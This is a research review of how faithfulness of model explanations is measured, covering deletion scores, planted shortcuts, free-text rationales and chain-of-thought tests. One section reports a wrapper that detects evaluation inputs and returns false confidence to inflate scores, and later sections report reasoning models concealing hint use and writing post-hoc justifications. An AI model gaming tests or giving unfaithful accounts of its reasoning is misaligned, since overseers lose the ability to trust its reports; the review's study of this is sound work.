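Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same highlights in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a model with four input features to prove it. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the model's output is 1.00 when all four are present. Three possible highlights, each with two features, score as follows:

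| Highlighted features | Output from highlight alone | Output without highlight | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Features 2 and 3 score best on sufficiency, and features 3 and 4 score best on comprehensiveness. Deleting features 1 to 4 one at a time would give falls of 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, so this method would select features 1 and 2, the worst pair on both scores. The features in this model work in combination, so the effect of deleting one is a poor guide to the effect of deleting two.

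Shanklin and colleagues do not treat the disagreement as a measurement error. A highlight can mean that the prediction depends on the highlighted words or that those words are enough for it, and the highlight alone does not show which is meant. One of these claims can be true when the other is false, so whoever picks a measure has to justify it by what the explanation is for.

Their main example is consumer credit. A US lender that refuses an application must give its principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rules forbids omitting any of them. Suppose an applicant's debts and missed payments would each have led to refusal on their own. A notice that named only the debts would have perfect sufficiency, but it would break the rule. Measuring comprehensiveness would reveal the omission, because the lender would still refuse the application if only the debts were removed.

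Similar conflicts occur with other measures. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that the same explanations can be the best by one measure (the share of important tokens one must remove to flip the decision) and the worst by sufficiency, and it calls the consistency of such measures questionable.

### Texts with holes in them

Both scores depend on how a model responds to text with words missing, which an ordinary classifier has not seen in training. Critics often object that nobody can tell whether confidence fell because the model lost information or because the input looked strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection needs a better argument. They point out that, for a particular trained model, removing the words clearly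 caused the drop in confidence.

Their own argument is that the size of the fall depends partly on accidents of how the model was built, whereas people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose a BERT model is trained to classify single words as positive or negative, using a sentiment dictionary. To test how much "great" matters, someone replaces it with the blank token that BERT uses for hidden words. The dictionary has no entry for a blank, so the model hasn't learned what to predict for one. Its output depends on its random starting weights and on settings the developer chose for other reasons. One copy of the model might give a blank a 50% chance of being positive and another copy 90%. "Great" would then seem important in the first copy and almost irrelevant in the second, though both had learned the same dictionary.

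How the words are removed also matters. Hase and colleagues removed random words from two datasets in five ways and measured how much accuracy the models lost. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the words with the blank token or stopped the network from attending to them. Cutting the words out, as ERASER does, lowered one type of model's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than the best method did. Replacing the words' numerical representations with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using the blank token did.

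They fix this by adding a copy of every training example, with the same label but most of the words masked at random, so that the model becomes familiar with incomplete text. The models became up to 22.9 points more accurate on such text, and the choice of removal method then made almost no difference. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by an average of 0.7 points.

The repair lowered LIME's comprehensiveness, on a scale of 0 to 100, from 33.9 to 22.1 on FEVER and from 39.8 to 28.6 on MultiRC. So for models with ordinary training, ERASER's formula may greatly overestimate how much confidence falls because important words are missing.

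Sufficiency can be misleading in the same way. Hase and colleagues tried a crude search that generates random highlights and keeps the best-scoring one, limited to about 1,000 runs of the model. On SNLI, the dataset from which e-SNLI was made, this gave ordinary models an average sufficiency of −1.5 points, meaning they were slightly more confident given the highlight alone than given the full text. Models trained on masked text averaged 15.4. Apparently the search had often found fragments that made the ordinary models very confident for no good reason.

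This random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Only one of the methods they tried was consistently better than random search. That method, which they developed, starts from several random highlights and improves each by small changes. They recommend it for models trained on masked text. But a highlight chosen for its sufficiency score needs some other evidence of its faithfulness, because the search was designed to optimize that score.

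Training on masked text also produces a new model, so an auditor cannot use the new model's scores to check a classifier that is already in use. Hase and colleagues cannot guarantee that their training removes all influence of the random starting point.

### Comparing scores between models

Even a perfect explanation can score badly if the model happens to rely on many words. Edin and colleagues show this with two models that simply add up weights for four words:

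- The first gives them weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4.
- The second gives them weights of 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2.

Both models output 1.0 when all four words are present, and their weights are the true importance scores. To measure comprehensiveness, Edin and colleagues delete the words one by one, most important first, and average the fall from 1.0 over all four steps. The falls are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 for the first model, which average 0.75, and 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 for the second, which average 0.90. To measure sufficiency, where lower is better, they delete the least important words first, and the second model scores 0.35 against the first model's 0.50. The second model gets better scores because it puts most of its weight on a single word, even though the two explanations are equally faithful.

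Combinations of words have a similar effect. Deleting one of two words changes nothing if either is enough for the prediction, but removes their whole effect if the model needs both. In two further toy models, the highest comprehensiveness any ranking could achieve was 0.60 when either word was enough and 0.925 when both were needed.

The same happens with real networks. Edin and colleagues tested Yelp reviews short enough to try every order of deletion. The highest attainable comprehensiveness was about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

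They propose to rescale each score by the range that the model allows on that text:

*normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)*

For both adding models, this gives a perfect comprehensiveness of 1 and a perfect sufficiency of 0. The rescaling that Li and colleagues use would leave the scores of 0.75 and 0.90 unchanged, because both models' outputs fall from 1.0 to 0 on an empty text.

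The limits are hard to find because the number of possible deletion orders grows so quickly with length. A text of four words has 24, and a text of 12 words has 479 million. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues build up the orders in steps, keeping only the few most promising at each one. If they keep five, a text of 100 words takes about 50,000 runs of the model, compared with 100 for the plain score. That took around a minute on one high-end processor, and texts of 512 tokens took about ten minutes each. Keeping five was enough for most datasets, but one collection of news articles needed 1,000.

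Whether normalising is worth the extra computation depends on what is being compared. It often changed which model looked most faithfully explained, but it seldom changed the ranking of attribution methods within one model. On long Yelp reviews, the sufficiency rankings before and after normalising had a correlation of 0.47 for models and 0.97 for attribution methods. The pattern held in nine of ten such comparisons, and the exception was sufficiency on SNLI. A researcher choosing between LIME and gradients for a single classifier can probably skip normalising, although Edin and colleagues caution that they tested a limited range of models and tasks.

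They found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared unnormalised scores between models. In one, Li and colleagues trained classifiers to be robust to small changes in their input and to focus on the words with high attribution scores. They reported better sufficiency and comprehensiveness than for ordinary classifiers in all settings. The explanations may be more faithful, but two other effects of the training could each improve the scores on their own. The training changes how many words the classifier relies on, and it includes texts with the low-scoring words masked, which are close to the texts used in the sufficiency test.

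### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

Hsia and colleagues show how far the scores can move when someone sets out to raise them. They put a wrapper around a finished classifier. Its main component is a detector, trained to recognise whether an input is a full text, a highlight on its own, or a text with its highlight removed. For the last two, it also guesses which label the highlight supported. The wrapper then does one of three things:

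1. It passes a full text to the original classifier and returns the usual prediction.
2. For a highlight on its own, it reports 100% confidence in the label.
3. For a text without its highlight, it reports 0% confidence in the label.

The detector can easily recognize texts with deleted words because they look so unlike normal ones. Only the deletion tests trigger the false confidence values, since ordinary users submit full texts and get the same predictions and highlights as before.

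On the movie reviews, with the top 10% of tokens as the highlight, the comprehensiveness of attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89. LIME's rose from 0.38 to 0.82. Random highlights went from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's score before inflation. The classifier's F1 was 92.4 throughout. (The paper prints identical deletion scores for random highlights on the movie reviews and on BoolQ, so one set may be a copying error. The results for the other highlights make the same point without it.)

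Sufficiency improved much less on the movie reviews, by 0.05 on average. The original classifier already averaged 86% confidence from the highlights alone, so sufficiency had little room to improve. It was also 78% confident with the highlights removed, which left plenty of room to raise comprehensiveness.

There is a limit to the combined gain. Subtracting ERASER's sufficiency from comprehensiveness cancels the confidence on the full text:

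*[m(x) − m(x∖r)] − [m(x) − m(r)] = m(r) − m(x∖r)*

The result cannot exceed 1. It is 0.45 in the film review example. The wrapper raised LIME's score on BoolQ from 0.16 to 1.00.

A developer would have to build such a wrapper on purpose, so its existence does not mean that published scores are fraudulent. But a high score is weak evidence when the person reporting it controls the model and has a reason to want one. Training on masked text protects only against accidental distortion, because a developer could wrap a model trained that way too.

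The detection tool EVAL-X, which evaluates highlights with a separate model trained on randomly masked texts, can also fail. Hsia and colleagues took the label a classifier had predicted for a review and highlighted the review's words most typical of that label in the training data, using nothing else about the classifier. With ten words, EVAL-X recovered the correct label 83.7% of the time, and with 100 words 92.4%, against 92.5% for the classifier itself. Hsia and colleagues treated a drop of more than 10% as detection, so these highlights passed. The highlights probably did contain real evidence for the label, but they had no connection to how the classifier had reached it.

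### Planting a reason and looking for it

All of these difficulties arise because nobody knows the true reason for a prediction. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, get around this by training a model whose reason they chose. They had seen that attribution methods can conflict badly. In one film review, one method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score of any word, two others gave it the lowest, and a fourth gave it a middling score.

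They start with an ordinary dataset, such as film reviews, and invent tokens that occur nowhere in it. In the simplest version, one token always means "negative" and another always means "positive". They copy some of the reviews, insert one of the tokens at a random place in each copy, and set the label to match the token, regardless of the review's content. Adding these copies makes the training data 20% larger. They then train one model on the enlarged data and another on the original.

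Two checks establish that the first model uses the planted tokens. It should almost always be right on a test set in which every review contains one, and the models scored at least 99.7%. As expected, the model trained on the original data did no better than guessing on the same test set, scoring 50%, so nothing else in those reviews can predict the label. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by at most 0.6 points on average, so the enlarged data had not made the model unusual in other ways.

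An attribution method passes if it ranks the planted tokens at the top. Bastings and colleagues also planted two harder shortcuts, because real ones often involve several words. Film-review classifiers, for example, learn to use phrases such as "3 out of 10", where the "3" means nothing alone. In one of the harder shortcuts, one token counts only if a second is present. In the other, two tokens are always present and their order determines the label. For both, they scattered single tokens through normal reviews, so that one token alone would not mark a review as artificial.

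The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top in short film reviews. LSTMs are an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Integrated gradients averages the gradients at many steps between a blank input and the real one.

| Method | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair |
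|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The best method for one network can be among the worst for another. Gradient length finds nearly every planted token in BERT, but for LSTMs it typically finds only one token of a pair. Multiplying the gradient by the input does roughly the opposite, working well for LSTMs and poorly for BERT. How well a method finds a single planted token also doesn't reliably predict how well it finds two.

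Small technical choices matter as much as the choice of method. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, so the token's gradient is also a list, which has to be reduced to one score. Treating the list as a vector and taking its length gave 0.99 for BERT with a single planted token. Taking the average gave about 0.4, because positive and negative numbers cancel. A paper that reports only that it used "gradients" omits this choice, which determines whether the method works.

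The ranking of methods differs from ERASER's, where LIME beat gradients on six of seven datasets. The difference could be due to the networks, the version of the gradient scores, or LIME's similarity to the deletion measures. Tests with planted shortcuts are more trustworthy for the question they address, because the right answer is known.

These tests address a narrow question, however. A method that finds an invented token may still miss a model's reliance on sarcasm or on the general tone of a review. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that other shortcuts could give different results. They tested only English texts with two labels, and each result comes from a single training run. The procedure also checks an attribution method on a specially trained model, so it cannot confirm the explanation of any particular prediction by the model people use.

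### Carrying the scores over to language models

Researchers can apply the same deletion tests to the words that a language model highlights as its reasons, but not to a written explanation, because it is not part of the input. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* therefore calls the measures unsuitable for natural-language explanations.

A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, is a partial exception because the model reads that text when it answers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) adapts sufficiency to chains of thought and also measures necessity, meaning whether the answer depended on the reasoning. One version of the necessity measure blocks part of the model's attention, much as ERASER deletes words, and records how the answer probabilities change. In a validation on two models whose order the researchers had predicted, all the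 measures distinguished the models, but this one reversed the predicted order. The gradient-based versions matched the prediction, and the paper uses those as its main measures. A comparison of two models is limited evidence, but it illustrates how a measure can give a statistically clear result and still rank models incorrectly.

### Reporting the scores

Anyone who publishes deletion scores can make them much easier to interpret with the following steps:

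1. Say what the explanation is for, and choose the score to match. Someone contesting a decision needs to know about omissions, so comprehensiveness matters most.
2. Print the formulas, including the sign of sufficiency, the highlight lengths and the divisor. Say whether the words were cut out or replaced, and with what.
3. Give the model's average confidence on the full text, on the highlight alone, on the text without the highlight, and on an empty text. Readers can then work out the main variants of the scores for themselves.
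4. Score random highlights of the same length on the same model, and report the difference.
5. Compare attribution methods within one model. To compare models, normalise the scores first.
6. Repeat the test on several training runs and, if possible, on a version trained with masked text. If the ranking of methods changes, report that.
7. Plant a shortcut of the kind that would be most worrying in a copy of the model, and check that the attribution method finds it.
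8. If the scores will decide a competition or an approval, have someone other than the developer run the tests, with access to the model itself and not only to its outputs.

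## Writing a free-text rationale before or after the answer

ERASER's deletion tests do not work on written explanations. So researchers who wanted systems to explain themselves in prose instead studied how a system produces its explanation, especially whether it writes the explanation before or after the answer.

In an explain-then-predict system, one network generates an explanation from the input, and another predicts the answer from the explanation. If the second network receives only the explanation, the input can affect the answer only through it. In a predict-then-explain system, a classifier chooses the answer and a text generator then produces a reason for it. That reason cannot have influenced the answer, and it may not match what did. The third design uses one model to generate the answer and the explanation as a single text, in which the later part can depend on the earlier part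 but doesn't have to.

### Both orders on e-SNLI

Camburu and colleagues built systems of the first two kinds when they released e-SNLI. In their predict-then-explain system, the classifier and the text generator shared one numerical representation of the two sentences, and the generator also received the predicted label as its first word. The system labeled 83.96% of test pairs correctly, almost the same as the 84.01% for a classifier that produced no explanations. The researchers then read the explanations for the first 100 test pairs and judged 34.68% correct among the 80 pairs that the system had labeled correctly.

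Camburu and colleagues built their explain-then-predict system from two separately trained networks. Accuracy fell to 81.71%, but the share of correct explanations rose to 64.27%. They concluded that when this system gives the right label, one can be more confident that it does so for the right reasons.

Other differences between the two systems could also have contributed to that improvement. The researchers chose the first system's settings for label accuracy and the second's for how well it predicted human explanations. The second system's generator could also look back at individual words of the input. Without that ability, only 49.8% of its explanations were correct.

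Another weakness of the system is that the network can infer the label from the explanation's phrasing. When it saw only human explanations, it recovered the right label 96.83% of the time, because people tend to phrase their reasons differently for each label. The content of an explanation isn't always enough to determine the label, since "A woman is a person" could explain either an implication or a contradiction, depending on the sentence pair.

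Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, argue that explain-then-predict is much less informative than it looks. A generator that has to explain the correct label must first infer that label. It can then write a sentence of the form "X implies Y", and the answering network can predict the label from that form alone, whatever the sentence says. Select-then-predict models have a similar problem, but their two networks have to develop a private code during training, whereas the human explanations used here already contain one.

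### Testing whether the explanation matters

Kumar and Talukdar's system, NILE, generates three explanations for every pair of sentences, one supporting each label. Another network then scores the explanations and picks a label. Since every label has an explanation in its own style, the style no longer indicates which label the generator preferred.

When the scoring network received only the explanations, its test accuracy was between 84.1% and 88.1%, depending on its design. When it also received the two sentences, accuracy rose to about 91%, close to the 91.5% of an ordinary classifier. But the network could then predict the answer from the sentences alone, so the researchers had to check whether it still used the explanations.

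They first removed parts of the input. In one version, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 33.8%, about chance, without the explanations, and to 69.4% without the sentences. By ERASER's logic, this suggests that the network used both. Then they replaced each explanation with one written for the same label but for a different pair of sentences. Accuracy was still 88.1%, though a network that relied on the content of the explanations should have failed. The network apparently used the form of each explanation to identify which label it was scoring, and then scored that label from the sentences alone.

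The researchers trained a new version to give mismatched explanations lower scores, and its accuracy in the same swapping test dropped to 35.3%. They acknowledge that the result doesn't rule out other shortcuts, since they had trained the network against this specific one.

Human ratings would not have revealed any of this. Annotators judged an average of 82.4 out of 100 explanations correct for the repaired system, and 81.4 for a predict-then-explain system that used the same generators but whose answers could not depend on the explanations.

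### Explanations as extra input on CoS-E

Rajani and colleagues used explanations mainly to improve accuracy. In their version of explain-then-predict, a language model trained on CoS-E wrote an explanation for each question, and a BERT classifier received the question and answer options along with the explanation, rather than the explanation alone.

On the first version of the dataset, which has three options per question, the explanations raised accuracy from 63.8% to 72.6%. On the harder second version, which has five options, accuracy was slightly lower with explanations (55.7%) than without (56.7%). Sometimes the explanation named the correct option but the classifier chose another. For a question about where to store spare linens, the explanation said a dresser drawer was the only place, but the classifier did not pick "dresser drawers".

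The explanations did sometimes affect the classifier's answers. When the researchers rewrote 50 of them to be misleading, its accuracy on those questions fell from 60% to 30%. But the linens example shows that the classifier can also answer without using the explanation, so the design does not guarantee that a particular answer depends on its explanation.

Rajani and colleagues also tried the opposite order, giving the language model the answer before it wrote the explanation. The two kinds of explanation were often identical or differed only in word order. People who saw an explanation without its question guessed the system's answer 42% of the time, whichever kind they saw. So a reader could not have told from the text whether the explanation or the answer came first.

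### One model for the answer and the explanation

Later researchers used T5, a language model that handles every task by turning one text into another, so it needs no separate classifier. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) put the word "explain" before the input and trained T5 to write the label followed by a reason, as in "negative explanation: the acting was terrible".

Their largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was 92.3% accurate on e-SNLI. Raters judged that 90% of its explanations supported its label, compared with 78% of the human explanations in the dataset. On CoS-E, the model was 82.7% accurate, but raters approved only 30% of its explanations and 16% of the dataset's own.

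On CoS-E, a model trained on 100 example explanations produced explanations about as good as those of a model trained on the full set. A model can evidently learn from very few examples what an explanation should look like. Narang and colleagues warn that their model might be inventing a reasonable explanation, with no guarantee that it describes why the model chose its label.

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, compared the joint design with explain-then-predict, using a smaller T5 for both. Separating explanation from prediction lowered accuracy on CoS-E. On the dataset's first version, the joint model was 64.8% accurate and the explain-then-predict system 53.5%.

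One reason is that an explanation normally adds to the question rather than replacing it. "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" is a sensible reason for answering "have fun", but someone who has not seen the question would not know how to use it. Even with human explanations, a network that did not see the questions scored 84.8%, against 90.4% for one that did. On the second version, the scores were 68.6% and 80.8%.

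The table collects the results as percentages. The studies used different networks and different judges, so comparisons are safest within a study.

| Study | Design | Dataset | Accuracy | Accuracy without explanations | Explanations judged good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camburu and colleagues | Answer first | e-SNLI | 84.0 | 84.0 | 35 |
| Camburu and colleagues | Explanation first, with wall | e-SNLI | 81.7 | 84.0 | 64 |
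| Kumar and Talukdar | Explanations first, no wall | e-SNLI | 90.7 | 91.5 | 91 |
| Rajani and colleagues | Explanation first, no wall | CoS-E, first version | 72.6 | 63.8 | – |
| Rajani and colleagues | Explanation first, no wall | CoS-E, second version | 55.7 | 56.7 | – |
| Narang and colleagues | One model, answer first | e-SNLI | 92.3 | – | 90 |
| Narang and colleagues | One model, answer first | CoS-E, second version | 82.7 | – | 30 |
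| Wiegreffe and colleagues | One model, answer first | e-SNLI | 90.8 | 91.0 | – |
| Wiegreffe and colleagues | One model, answer first | CoS-E, first version | 64.8 | 69.2 | – |
| Wiegreffe and colleagues | Explanation first, with wall | e-SNLI | 89.1 | 91.0 | – |
| Wiegreffe and colleagues | Explanation first, with wall | CoS-E, first version | 53.5 | 69.2 | – |

The first three figures in the last column count only cases where the system gave the right label. Narang and colleagues instead checked whether the explanation supported the model's predicted label, right or wrong. Better language models account for much of the improvement over time. Kumar and Talukdar rebuilt Camburu's explain-then-predict system with newer networks, and their annotators judged 92% of its explanations correct, while the original had scored 64%.

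### Two tests of association

A joint model could learn labeling and explaining as two unrelated skills. Wiegreffe and colleagues devised two tests of whether their T5 models had done so.

The first test adds random noise to the numbers that represent each input word, in growing amounts. If the labels begin to change while the explanations stay as good as before, or the reverse, then the two cannot be closely connected. To score the explanations, the researchers used trained models as readers:

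*rationale quality = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone*

On the first version of CoS-E, accuracy fell most sharply as the noise variance rose from 15 to 20, and rationale quality was lowest at 20. For the hamburger question, the model still answered "have fun" at 15 and gave a usable reason. At 20, it produced neither a valid answer nor a valid explanation. Results on the other datasets were similar, so the models passed the test.

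The second test asks whether the label and the explanation depend on the same input words. For each input word, the researchers added up gradient scores over the output tokens:

*importance of word i for the label = Σ |gradient of the token's score with respect to word i|*, summed over the tokens of the label

Summing over the explanation's tokens gives a word's importance for the whole explanation. The researchers then hid the 10%, 20% or 30% of words that mattered most for the label, retrained the model on the altered texts, and checked whether its explanations got worse. They also did the reverse, hiding the words that mattered most for the explanation and checking the labels. In both directions and on all three datasets, hiding these words made the model's output worse than hiding random words did.

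An explanation fails these tests if it stays the same when the answer changes, or if it depends on different words than the answer does. Such an explanation is very unlikely to describe what produced the answer. Passing is much weaker evidence, because an invented justification would pass too. Suppose the model answers "have fun" only because "friends" and "fun" often occur together in its training text, and then writes that people enjoy eating with their friends. This explanation would pass both tests, since noise that obscures "friends" would spoil both the answer and the explanation, and both would depend on that word, but it would still give a reason the model had not used.

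The models also write the label first, which makes the tests easier to pass because the explanation can follow the label whatever produced it. Rationale quality is an imperfect measure here too. Readers are scored on the correct answer, so an explanation of a wrong answer lowers the score even if it reflects the model's reasons well. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge this confusion between bad explanations and bad labels, and describe the two properties they test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

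### Searching for contradictions

Another way to catch a bad explanation is to find a second one from the same model that contradicts it. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, did this for the explain-then-predict system trained on e-SNLI. They kept the first sentence of each pair and searched for a new second sentence that would make the system contradict itself:

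1. Take the system's explanation for the original pair.
2. Write statements that contradict it, by deleting "not" or by moving its content into the template of another label. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
3. Give each statement to a network trained in reverse, which reads the first sentence and an explanation and writes a second sentence to match.
4. Run the original system on the new pair, and record a contradiction if its explanation is exactly one of the statements from step 2.

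In one case, the first sentence described a man snowboarding in midair. When the second sentence was "A guy is outside in the snow", the system explained its answer with "Snowboarding is done outside." When it was "The guy is outside", the explanation was "Snowboarding is not done outside."

Starting from 9,824 test pairs, the search found 1,044 contradictions, of which 540 were distinct. The researchers checked 100 by hand and found that 82 used realistic sentences. This suggests about 443 realistic contradictions, a success rate of about 4.5%. The method counts only exact matches, so it would miss any contradiction worded differently. The researchers also tried three times to find contradictions by hand and failed each time, so a few unsuccessful manual checks are poor evidence that a model is consistent.

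Two contradictory explanations can both be faithful. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a system that answers questions about a picture of a dog. It says that there is an animal in the picture because there is a dog, but that there is no husky because there is no dog. The system may have recognised the dog while processing the first question and missed it while processing the second. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the fault would lie in the system's decisions. Finding a contradiction therefore shows that either the explanations or the decisions are faulty, and further work is needed to determine which.

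### Chain of thought has no wall

A language model that writes a chain of thought also explains before it predicts. But it can still read the question when it answers, as Rajani's classifier could. It can take its answer from the reasoning, work it out again from the question, or combine the two. Kumar and Talukdar had already noted that when they joined the sentences and all three explanations into one text, they could not control whether the network used the explanations. One such network was 91.7% accurate with explanations and 91.2% without them.

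Researchers therefore have to edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In the best-known early study, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's reasoning averaged four sentences, and the researchers altered it in four ways.

Researchers cut off a model's rationale after each sentence and asked for an answer at once. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after the full rationale, the remaining sentences probably did not determine that answer.

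They also added a mistake to one sentence of the reasoning and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television, and 24% of those owned at least four. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning but left the question unchanged. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

In the third test, another model reworded the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question. This would remove any information hidden in the choice of words. In the final test, rows of dots replaced the reasoning, to check whether the model benefited merely from having more text to process before answering.

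Lanham and colleagues summarised the first two tests by plotting how often the altered reasoning led to the original answer and measuring the area over that curve. Suppose the answers match 40% of the time with none of the reasoning, 60% with half of it and 100% with all of it. With straight lines between these points, the area is 0.35. An area of zero means the reasoning never changed the answer.

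| Questions | Area, reasoning cut short | Area, mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
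| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The model relied on its reasoning most in algebra and hardly at all in easy science questions, most of which it could answer without any. In logic, the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy. Rewording the reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy, so its benefit did not seem to come from information hidden in the wording. Replacing the reasoning with dots did not help, so the benefit did not seem to come from extra processing either.

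Larger models tended to rely on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight datasets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, reliance on reasoning also fell as models got larger and as problems got easier. Lanham and colleagues suggest that anyone who needs faithful reasoning may have to use a less capable model.

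The researchers caution that their tests could rule out particular kinds of failure but could not confirm faithfulness, because they had no independent view of the model's internal process. Reasoning may correctly describe how the model reached its answer without changing that answer, or may change the answer while omitting something important. A model that reads the reasoning closely could also notice an inserted mistake and correct it, leaving its answer unchanged.

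The study takes its definition of faithfulness from Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 paper, as does *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), but it does not cite the papers that introduced e-SNLI, CoS-E or ERASER, all of which the T5 study by Wiegreffe and colleagues had drawn on. Some of the same ideas still appear in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, which replaces the reasoning with a misleading version, much as Kumar and Talukdar swapped explanations, and checks whether the model follows that version or keeps the answer it would have given anyway.

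### When the reasoning drives the answer

Many current language models are reasoning models, trained to write long chains of thought before they answer. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that a single chain can contain both reasoning that determines the answer and reasoning that no longer affects it.

On some problems, the model clearly does not have the answer when it starts reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers stopped a model after each step and asked for its answer. Of the questions the model eventually got right, it could answer fewer than 4% after the first step, and accuracy rose gradually from there. In a related test on search puzzles, described in *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), researchers cut the reasoning at various points, let the model continue several times from each, and counted how often it reached its original answer.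 The typical share first reached 90% between 40% and 80% of the way through, depending on the model and the puzzle. It jumped by 11 to 44 percentage points around when the model first tried a possible value. The paper cautions that such measurements describe the written reasoning and do not establish how the model computes its answer.

The last part of the chain often matters less. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the probability of the final answer after every step. The model usually moved quite suddenly from unstable guesses to a confident answer, often in one step and well before the reasoning ended. Later steps left the probability unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on performance. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites another study in which the reasoning stops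 influencing the answer later, at 70% to 85% of its length. The position evidently varies with the models, tasks and measures, but a reader who gives every step equal weight will overestimate the influence of the later ones.

For other decisions, the outcome seems to be fixed before the model writes anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model would call an external tool, such as a search engine. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, and it could predict the decision with high confidence, in some cases before the first word of reasoning. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, so they also altered the activity it had identified. This reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the model's reasoning then often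 justified the new decision. Kumar and Talukdar suspected something similar of explain-then-predict systems, and this study adds direct evidence from inside the network.

These findings are compatible. Choosing whether to use a tool may take a single step that the model can do internally, while a puzzle requires intermediate results that it has to write down. This would fit Lanham's results on easy and hard questions, but the newer studies use different models and methods and do not test this explanation directly.

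*The Last Word Often Wins* also identifies a flaw in some tests that edit a finished chain of thought. The chain usually states the answer near the end, and a model asked for its answer tends to copy that statement without checking the earlier steps. Editing an earlier step may then leave the answer unchanged, even though the model needed that step when it wrote the chain. Lanham and colleagues partly avoided this problem by having the model rewrite the rest of its reasoning after each inserted mistake. Researchers therefore have to distinguish reasoning the model needed to find an answer from reasoning it needs to repeat one. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) makes a related distinction between whether a model needs its reasoning and whether wrong reasoning constrains what it writes next.

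Training can affect how much the reasoning influences the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 result in which training that rewarded only correct answers lowered measured faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 report by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that when reasoning models used a hint, they mentioned it only 25% to 39% of the time. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

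*Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) changes the model's weights instead of editing the text. The method makes the model unlearn the content of one reasoning step, then checks whether its prediction changes. If it does, the model's stored knowledge of that step probably contributed to the original answer. After unlearning some steps, the model wrote reasoning that supported a different answer. People did not find the most influential steps plausible as explanations.

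*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) finds a similar gap in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. It measures how closely the concepts in the written reasoning match those active inside the network, and how much the reasoning affects the answer. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.04 on easy science questions and 0.12 on school mathematics problems. Reasoning can therefore mention the same concepts that the network is processing and still have little effect on the answer. For the same reason, Wiegreffe's test of shared input words could not establish faithfulness.

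## Editing the input to test a language model's self-explanation

Researchers can also edit the input instead of the model's reasoning, rerun the model, and check whether the new answer is what the explanation implies. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) gives a practical reason for studying inputs and outputs. The models are so large, and often so closed, that gradient methods are almost impossible to use.

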